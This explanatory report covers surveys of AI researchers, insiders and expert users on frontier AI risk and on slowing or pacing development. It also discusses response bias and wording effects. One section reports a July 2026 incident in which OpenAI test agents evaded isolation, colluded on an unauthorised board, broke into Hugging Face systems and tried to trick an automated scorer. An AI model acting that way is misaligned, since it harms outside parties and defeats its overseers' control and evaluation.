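# What AI developers and expert users think about the risks of frontier AI and about slowing it down

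## Who the insiders and expert users are, and what slowing AI could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The people who build these systems, study them or work with them every day disagree about how dangerous the systems may become and whether to slow their development. Few of their positions are simply "for" or "against". In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on ways of controlling the speed of AI development but did not ask any company to slow down. Understanding a position like that requires knowing who holds it and what question they are answering.

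### Three overlapping groups

AI researchers publish research on AI, usually from universities. Insiders work, or recently worked, at a frontier AI company. Expert users are skilled professionals, such as programmers or mathematicians, who regularly use frontier AI in their work. The groups overlap. For example, an engineer at Anthropic who writes code with an AI assistant and publishes papers on AI belongs to all three.

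Insiders can observe a model months before the public can, and some models are never released outside the company. University researchers depend largely on what companies release or publish, though they have no employer with a product to sell. Expert users know how well a released system does the work of their own trade, but that tells them little about the next system or how its developer tests it.

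A finding about one group therefore does not carry over to another, and the largest surveys cover AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, so the sample could not include an OpenAI engineer who publishes nothing. Among those invited, researchers working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) had found the same lean towards universities in a 2019 survey. "Industry" is also a much wider category than "frontier AI company", since it includes any business that employs people who publish on AI.

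The label "AI expert" raises a similar difficulty. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pollsters normally weight responses so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Pew could not do this because nobody has a reliable count of AI experts.

Interviews reach insiders more directly than surveys do, but in much smaller numbers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, and nine were at universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from present systems to AI that can do AI research, while university researchers more often saw major obstacles. The sample was small and not random, so the interviews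 cannot measure the size of that gap, but they suggest that surveys of conference authors may not represent the views of researchers at companies such as OpenAI.

### Capability risk and the Hugging Face incident

Capability risk is the danger from what an AI system can do, whether people misuse the system or lose control of it. Hacking is an example. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wrote in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. A company can use that ability to repair its own programs, but a criminal can also use it to break into them.

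An example of loss of control occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a standard test of hacking ability, and a large number of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Many had received by mistake tasks that had no solution, and they worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer. Their recorded reasoning shows that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

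Early reports, including Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) in late July, said the models had broken in to steal the answers to their test. A month later, METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to OpenAI's testing.

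METR's investigators acknowledge the limits of their account. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are estimates. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The break-in itself is well established, since OpenAI disclosed it and published its own findings on the same day as METR (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The incident is good evidence that current agents can act together on a large scale against their developer's intentions, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on what later systems can do and how well people contain them.

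### Automated AI research

Many insiders worry most about automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and so speed up AI's own development. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed tended to expect it in stages. At first, AI tools make human researchers faster. Later, the systems complete parts of a project by themselves while people set the direction. In the last stage, they run the whole cycle, from idea to experiment to improved model, and people become the slowest part of the process.

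Anthropic offers an example of the early part of this path. According to Nolan, the company published research in June 2026 showing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. But writing code is only part of research, and several interviewees expected choosing which experiments are worth running to be harder to automate than carrying them out. A high share of AI-written code is mainly evidence of progress in carrying out experiments.

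Automated AI research is also distinct from an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last, until the process needs no people. AI research could be automated without causing an explosion if, for example, a shortage of computing power limited experiments. One interviewee said that automated research "just speeds up other threat models." Even without an explosion, faster development would leave less time to notice and correct a problem.

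### Four questions that people confuse

Public debate about these risks tends to run four questions together:

1. How likely is a catastrophe?
2. Should development go slower now?
3. Should the means to slow it exist?
4. Would you slow down if others did?

One person can consistently answer "unlikely, no, yes, yes". A researcher at a frontier AI company might put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and, like most people, call that unlikely. She might not want her company to slow down now, because its rivals would carry on and build the same systems a few months later. The risk would hardly fall, and a company she considers careful would lose its influence.

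She still wants the means to slow AI down to exist. Her 5% estimate is based on today's evidence, and next year's tests might raise it to 30%. If governments and companies waited until then to work out how to check on each other, they might finish too late. Preparing has downsides even if no one ever uses the result, but they are far smaller than those of an actual slowdown. She would also slow down if others did, because her main objection is losing ground to rivals. She would then only have to weigh delayed benefits against reduced risk. If she thinks a year's delay for everybody would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, she may well decide the delay is worth it.

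The reasoning can fail at several points. Someone who thinks the true risk is one in a million has little reason to fund preparations. Someone who distrusts governments may fear that tools for slowing AI would be used to control who may build it. And someone who thinks the danger is already pressing will support slowing AI now, even if it hurts their own company. These people disagree with the imagined researcher about facts or values, but they haven't shown that she contradicts herself.

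Her "no" on slowing now could come from a person who wants AI to advance as fast as possible or from one who only refuses to slow down alone. A survey's wording determines which of these views it measures. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic, with the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." This removes competition from the question, so a researcher who chose "slower" was expressing a view about everyone's speed, not calling on any single company to hold back.

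### Slowdown, pause, pacing and ban

A slowdown is any reduction in how fast AI advances. One company can slow down alone, or a whole industry can do so together. A slowdown can also happen without anyone choosing it, for instance if chips run short.

A pause is a temporary stop to some or all frontier AI development. The word entered public debate in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. People have used the word loosely since. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records that the public letters of 2023 became known collectively as "the Pause letters", although one of them, from the Center for AI Safety, compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not request a pause. The shared nickname makes a view about how likely the risk is look like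 a view about whether to slow AI now.

A pause can also be conditional. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk, and according to Nolan, the company has pledged to stop development at that level until it can build better controls. Such a threshold is a red line, meaning a capability or behaviour that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments once a system reaches it. Several outside experts thought that the Hugging Face incident might have crossed OpenAI's line, but at the end of July the company had not confirmed whether it had.

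Pacing is deliberate control over how fast frontier AI advances, by agreement among companies or countries. A company can pause its own work at any time, but pacing the frontier requires others to take part. Pacing does not imply any particular speed. An agreement might restrict only automated AI research, or it might change nothing until a warning sign appears. Because every party fears that the others will cheat, pacing depends on verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the terms.

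A ban forbids a kind of system or activity, broad or narrow, and has no planned end. Field and colleagues quote an international statement from Beijing saying that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". A law with that wording would prohibit only unapproved self-copying and self-improvement, and would still allow most frontier development. Someone can support such a law but oppose a general pause, or support pacing but oppose both.

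### Four survey terms

The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed from lowest to highest. If five people put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the median is 5%, but the mean, or average, is 16.2% because one very high answer pulls it up. When 1,321 AI researchers were asked in 2023 about the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, their answers also had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a headline could accurately report either number.

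Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who led the survey, compares this with a 2025 survey of similar size that had a 4% response rate. A low response rate leaves more room for error if the people who didn't answer think differently from those who did, but it doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

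That error is non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. When Müller and Bostrom ran the survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), a conference speaker refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, far too few to show whether the majority who never replied disagreed. Grace's team tried to prevent the problem by paying respondents and by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", with no mention of risk. People who select themselves into a sample can differ enormously from the profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that visitors to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same extinction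 question before the event began.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would be before machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others how likely this was within a fixed number of years. The 50% point was 17 years away in answers to the first question and 34 years away in answers to the second. Both figures were sooner than the previous year's 37 years, which combined the two wordings, so the shift towards earlier dates was reliable even though the framing effect made the date itself unreliable.

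## How dangerous AI researchers think AI is

Most AI researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm, but about half also see at least a 5% chance that it leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. Both findings come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. In a larger survey by University College London, only about 3% of researchers named a threat to humanity's existence when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. The first survey's figure reflects how likely researchers think such a catastrophe is, while the second reflects whether it is their greatest worry. Each team has also criticised the other's methods.

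### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Grace's team at first invited authors from two leading publication venues, and in 2023 it invited authors from six. Before each round, trial respondents work through the questions aloud and explain how they interpret each one. The team announces each round in advance and sends many reminders. AI Impacts puts the cost of paying respondents at about $100,000, or $50 each for some 2,000 people.

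No respondent sees the whole survey. Most questions go to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents, so that the team can ask more questions and try several wordings of the same one. In 2023, only 1,321 of the 2,778 participants answered the best-known extinction question, because the others received a different wording. This has misled some readers, since it can look as if half the participants refused to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

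In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked each AI researcher two questions about extinction. The first was how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The second, which had three versions, was more direct and concerned the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered only the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other. The share of people who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. Wording also greatly affected forecasts of dates. Researchers expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116.

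The median estimate of the danger was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the questions in the different rounds "nearly identical". A separate team found a lower figure in 2019, when the median respondent in *Forecasting AI Progress* gave 2% to a similar question. Between the 2016 and 2023 rounds, the date by which researchers expected machines to have an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047. The median estimate of the danger did not rise, even though an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. Perhaps researchers think the technology is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Respondents may also choose 5% as a round number meaning "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", in which case the median could stay the same while their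 opinions changed.

Researchers answered the 2023 survey in October of that year, almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2024 round is the latest in the series, with 1,580 respondents who had published at leading venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their expectations in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 people in its own previous round. Chance error on a percentage from 1,580 people is at most about two and a half points, so the smaller sample affects accuracy much less than who chose to reply. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing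 or stopping frontier AI development, though this is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

### Hope and fear in the same people

In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought that machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

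A researcher can be optimistic about AI and still think it might cause human extinction. She might give a 65% chance to a good future, 20% to one that is neither good nor bad, 10% to a bad one and 5% to extinction. A headline could accurately describe her as hopeful or as alarmed. AI Impacts concludes that confident optimists and confident pessimists are both rare.

Respondents were also concerned about harms other than extinction. The survey listed eleven harmful scenarios that AI might cause or worsen within thirty years, and for each, at least a third of participants thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was justified. The spread of misinformation ranked highest, at more than 80%, according to Gizmodo. Majorities also felt this level of concern about rulers using AI to control their populations, growing economic inequality, and engineered viruses, which are a capability risk.

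Bao and colleagues (2025) found the same mixture with a different method. They surveyed 2,352 scientists who had published on AI and used latent profile analysis, a statistical technique that sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers. The largest group was "ambivalent", meaning its members saw both high risks and high benefits. The table gives the survey's results as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report them in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

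| Attitude to AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be plainly positive, but also twice as likely to be ambivalent. Experts seem to have a stronger sense of both the good and the harm AI might do. Bao and colleagues measured perceptions of risk in general rather than extinction specifically, so their figures cannot confirm the 5% estimate. But the figures make it less likely that the mixture of hope and fear Grace's team found is due to how it words its questions.

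### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues designed their survey partly in reaction to this kind of forecasting. They wanted to know what AI researchers care about, and whether technology companies and a few famous scientists represent the profession's views. They used a large online repository of research papers to compile a list of 165,226 people who had written about AI between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, and respondents were not paid. The team published its full analysis in March 2026, when the responses were nearly two years old.

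The 4,260 people in the final dataset worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23% is a combined figure for industry and government, so the survey provides little information about insiders at frontier AI companies. The survey also went beyond the core of the field to include scientists who apply AI in other disciplines and social scientists who study it.

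These researchers were much more positive about the balance of AI's risks and benefits than the British public, whom the Office for National Statistics surveyed in 2023. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public, while 87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought either that the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

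The difference between researchers and the public almost disappeared when both groups picked possible harms from a list. Both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed on the fourth, which was worse customer service for the public and less social contact for researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, because the researchers were sampled worldwide and the public nationally the year before. However, they found no major differences between the researchers based in Britain and the rest.

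According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Pew's 2025 survey found that AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. A researcher's optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they are satisfied with how governments handle it.

### The one thing that worries them most

The London team's most quoted result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 answers. Researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Roughly 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. More respondents worried that the public misunderstands AI (5.4%) or that people exaggerate what it can do (5.1%).

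O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology" whose harms depend on how people use it. The researchers surveyed in 2024 did think first of fraud, propaganda and unemployment, but the 3.4% figure depends on how the coders defined existential risk. They created separate categories for "alignment and control", meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent in the disempowerment category foresaw the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable, which is close to the outcome that Grace's team describes in its extinction question. Adding these four categories to existential risk raises the share to at most 12%, and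 probably somewhat less, because one answer could fall into several categories.

Karanam, who spent a summer reading the answers as the survey's main coder, makes a similar qualification in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future systems. She also found that few of those who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant. Someone who wrote only "bad actors" may have meant fake videos or biological weapons. Malicious use is a capability risk in either case, so the 3% figure does not mean that the other 97% of researchers had no great concern about what powerful AI could do.

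About the same share of respondents in universities and in industry named existential risk. The two groups differed more on whether AI companies should be free to train their systems on any publicly available data, a question closer to business interests. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of industry respondents thought companies should be free to do this, compared with 20% of the British public, and that academics were closer to the public's view.

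### How "a 5% chance" and "3% name it first" can both be true

The two results can both be right, because Grace's team reports the probability that researchers give to extinction, while the London team reports the share of researchers who put existential risk first. Suppose a hundred researchers all believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. They are also nearly certain that criminals will use AI for fraud, that some of their students will stop learning to write, and that false videos will circulate before the next election. Asked for their greatest worry, three name extinction and the rest name something they expect to see within a few years. Grace's team would report a median of 5%, and the London team would report that 3% put existential risk first.

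People can think about ordinary dangers in a similar way. A homeowner may accept a real chance of a serious fire over the decades she lives in her house, and pay for insurance every year, without naming fire as her greatest worry.

The results for misinformation show how strongly the question format affects the numbers. More than 80% of respondents to Grace's survey thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 8.8% in the London survey named it as their one worry. A change in opinion is unlikely to explain the gap, since the surveys were only nine months apart. The London question allowed one answer and there were dozens of possible ones, so even the most common worry drew little more than a tenth of responses. Format also affected the results within the London survey. The use of data without consent was among the top three harms when researchers could tick several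 boxes, but in the open question only 4.0% wrote about privacy and 1.1% about training data.

The London result is good evidence about researchers' priorities, and it counts against the picture of a profession preoccupied with the end of the world. It is weak evidence of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, because the team did not ask. Policymakers may need those estimates more, since a government that believed the 5% figure would have strong reasons to act on it even if no researcher had ranked extinction first.

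The two teams surveyed different people, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in opinion. Grace's respondents had all published at leading AI venues, while the London list included anyone who had posted an AI paper to the repository. Nobody has yet asked one sample both questions, which would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

### Objections to the Expert Survey

Several researchers invited to take Grace's 2023 survey object to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them reflected the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to outperform humans at every task,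 which not every researcher accepts. In a smaller survey of 475 of the association's members, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level ability.

This objection applies to the questions that assume such machines will exist. If a respondent thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will ever exist, and a 10% chance that they will cause extinction if they do, her overall estimate is 5%, but she will answer 10% to a question that assumes they exist. The best-known extinction question is only about "future AI advances" and doesn't make that assumption, and its median answer was also 5%.

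Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complains that it invites "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how it would come about. A percentage alone doesn't show the reasoning behind it. One respondent may be thinking of an engineered virus and another of machines that nobody can switch off, and a government would need different measures against each. This makes the number less useful for choosing a policy, but not necessarily too high. Without a specified mechanism, respondents might equally overlook some routes to disaster and underestimate the risk.

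Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats extinction from AI as one of its main concerns. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. She adds in *Scientific American* that she has written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. The funders' interests may still have influenced which questions the team asked. However, readers can examine the wording, and the 2019 survey by another team found a lower median that was still well above zero.

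### Who replies

The most serious doubt concerns non-response bias, since 85% of the invited researchers did not answer in 2023. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. He estimated that about 20% of the whole profession would then give extinction at least a 10% chance, compared with 40% of the survey's respondents.

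A survey can overstate researchers' worry if worried researchers are more likely to reply. In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 researchers are invited, and 180 of them are worried, meaning they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a third of the worried researchers and 11% of the others reply, the survey gets 150 answers, a response rate of 15%. Of those respondents, 40% are worried, compared with 18% of the profession. With a bias that large, the median estimate across the profession would also be below 5%. Even so, almost one in five researchers would see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

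Grace gives several reasons to think the true bias is much smaller. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few respondents quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said that the social effects of very capable machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many committed safety researchers could be in the sample. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" had the same median as everyone else, 5%. People who had hardly considered the issue are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they were worried about it.

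That finding appears to conflict with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey in which the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In that survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% knew a basic concept from safety research. Both results can be true, because researchers can think about the social effects of AI without knowing the technical literature on safety. But the results don't show whether learning more would make researchers more worried, or whether worried people are more likely to study the subject.

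Grace's evidence is also weaker against the opposite bias, in which researchers who find talk of extinction silly skip the survey. Dietterich is a clear example, since he declined because of what he thought of the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, didn't respond either, but because she rarely answers requests for extra work from strangers. Only refusals like Dietterich's bias the result in a predictable direction. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might account for about 10% of non-respondents, a figure she considers too high. Mitchell suspects that busy senior people don't respond and that the sample leans towards junior researchers. She also objects that Grace's list of venues leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

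For some traits, the team could measure which groups replied less often. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so the errors from underrepresenting these two groups partly cancel out.

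### The dispute over the London response rate

Grace has scrutinized the London survey in the same way. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for it, but Grace puts the rate at 4%, although both start from the same 99,516 invitations.

| What counts as a response | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completing it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
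| Being in the final analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The 7.6% rate includes 2,277 people who did not finish the survey. The published findings are based on the 4,260 people in the last row, so 4.3% is the more relevant rate. Grace's 15% also includes some people who did not finish. If 95% of her respondents reached the last page, about 14% of those invited completed her survey, so the fairest comparison is 14% with 5.3%. Both rates are low. A study that Grace cites suggests a response rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and Bao and colleagues got 8% from a similar population.

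Grace also criticised the London team for excluding a fifth of its completed surveys and for being unclear about how it had chosen whom to invite. O'Donovan and colleagues largely answered these criticisms in the analysis they published in March 2026. They explained how they built the list of authors and said they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which suggests that the exclusions followed a research ethics rule and did not depend on anyone's opinions. They also drew invitees from the list at random rather than picking them by hand. The low response rate is harder to answer. Because the survey was unpaid, it may have attracted people with an unusual interest in the social side of AI, who might be more inclined than their colleagues to name a social problem as their greatest worry.

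The dispute about percentages stems from a disagreement about what AI researchers are experts in. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that forecasting surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Training neural networks does not teach anyone to predict how societies will respond to them. Dietterich says that most people answering these surveys are not doing a careful risk analysis.

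Grace accepts that the numbers are rough estimates but argues that they are still useful. Her surveys disproved the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it had been true. She also argues that any policy on AI, including doing nothing, depends on guesses about the future, so a government that ignores researchers' guesses will have to rely on someone else's. Her first argument is stronger. A median of 5% is good evidence that a large part of the field does not regard the danger as negligible, even with the heavy response bias in Christiano's example, though it is poor evidence that the true risk is 5%, because thousands of people can share the same mistake.

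### Asking about each risk separately

Dietterich wanted research that assesses each risk in turn, and a recent study attempts something similar. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings, here over three rounds. This gives people time to correct misunderstandings and reduces the influence of famous participants.

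The experts judged how likely each risk was to cause harm at five levels of severity by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial damage, or civilisation-scale harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to dangerous capabilities, which include deception, hacking and self-copying by AI systems. They gave 16.6% to competition between developers or states, which may push them to release unsafe systems.

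These figures are much higher than the 5% in Grace's survey and cover a much shorter period, but the threshold is far lower than extinction, since a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. The low threshold helps to explain why the estimate for inequality and unemployment, which few people expect to kill a million people by 2030, stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions. The estimates for environmental harm, power centralisation, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks also stayed above 10%. The study also reports averages, which can be much higher than medians. In Grace's 2023 survey, the average answer to the main extinction question was more than three times the median.

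Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that a small change in the definition of "catastrophic" could move a risk across the 10% line. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis, according to the paper. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the experts rated all 24 risks on the same scale. They placed dangerous AI capabilities and the race to build AI above familiar problems such as false information, which came fifth for severity. The order was different in the London survey, where misinformation drew more than twice as many answers as existential risk. Respondents there said what was on their minds, while the panel rated how much harm each risk could do.

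## Survey answers on whether AI should be developed more slowly

In an October 2023 survey, slightly more AI researchers wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress. Three years later, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Differences between the two surveys could explain much, and perhaps all, of this large apparent change of opinion.

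### The 2023 question about the best pace

Grace and colleagues asked researchers what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally. AI Impacts gives the results for the 675 people who answered, and the last column below converts the percentages into approximate numbers of people.

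| Preferred pace | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 32 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 202 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 182 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 154 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 105 |

In total, 38.4% chose a faster pace and 34.7% a slower one. The gap of 3.7 points is about 25 people, and in a sample of this size chance alone could shift it by six points in either direction. The survey therefore doesn't show which side was larger in the profession as a whole. Neither answer had a majority, so campaigners on either side could accurately say that most respondents did not choose the other.

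Four-fifths of respondents chose the current speed or one step slower or faster. Among the rest, three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". Few respondents seem to have wanted anything as drastic as a pause, although the scale had no option for stopping.

The question was about hope, so the answers don't show which policies researchers would support. A researcher might feel most optimistic about slower progress and still oppose any laws meant to slow AI development, because she expects governments to write them badly. The question also covered only five years, so someone who expects dangerous systems only in the 2040s could consistently want fast progress until 2028 and caution later.

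Respondents who worried about AI did not always want to slow it down. In the full survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. If the 675 people who answered the question about speed were typical, at least 23% of them gave such an outcome that much chance but did not choose a slower pace. Many may have preferred a different remedy, since 70% of those asked wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, twice the share who wanted slower progress.

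For the 2024 round, AI Impacts describes how fast researchers expected AI to progress, not how fast they wanted it to. A researcher who expects AI sooner than she once did may still wish it would arrive later.

### "As quickly as possible"

In their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Those who disagreed did not necessarily want a slowdown, because a researcher who likes the current speed, or would even prefer to go a little faster, could also disagree.

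The London team also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining the term. About 51% of researchers agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team's first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists this "sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, a statistically significant difference.

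One possible reason is that people who expect the technology to arrive regardless see little point in delaying its benefits. Enthusiasm about AI could also lead people to hold both opinions. The survey shows only that the two tend to occur together.

Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI systems as their main worry (about 5%, compared with 1% of other researchers). Those who did not think it inevitable worried more about hype (10%, compared with 2%). So the group that was more supportive of speed also had a larger share of people who feared losing control of AI, though the people who feared this may not have been the ones who supported speed. Some of the opposition to speed probably came from researchers who thought that companies were rushing out products that don't work well, and who might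 support a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with capability risk.

In the open question about researchers' greatest worry, only 1.6% of answers (about 60 people) concerned the speed of development, and 1.0% (about 37 people) concerned the possibility that progress might stall. The researchers who mentioned speed were not clearly asking for slower frontier research. One complained that the industry was putting AI into "almost everything" and that it had become hard to "separate facts from fiction", which is about how fast AI products spread. These figures do not measure how many researchers would like a slower pace, because speed often matters as a cause of other problems. A researcher who fears mass unemployment may want AI to advance slowly so that workers have time to retrain, but she will write "jobs" when asked for her main worry.

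### The survey reported in November 2026

On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle presents this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, and links it to alarm about self-improving systems and catastrophic risk. In 2023, 34.7% chose a slower pace, so a majority would be a rise of at least 15 percentage points.

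The new figure combines researchers who want to slow frontier development with those who want to stop it. It would be 51% if 45% wanted to slow down and 6% wanted to stop, but also if 20% wanted to slow down and 31% wanted to stop. In the first case, researchers might support modest measures, such as longer safety tests before each release. In the second, almost a third of the field would want frontier AI companies to end this work. The public also distinguishes between the two positions. In *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

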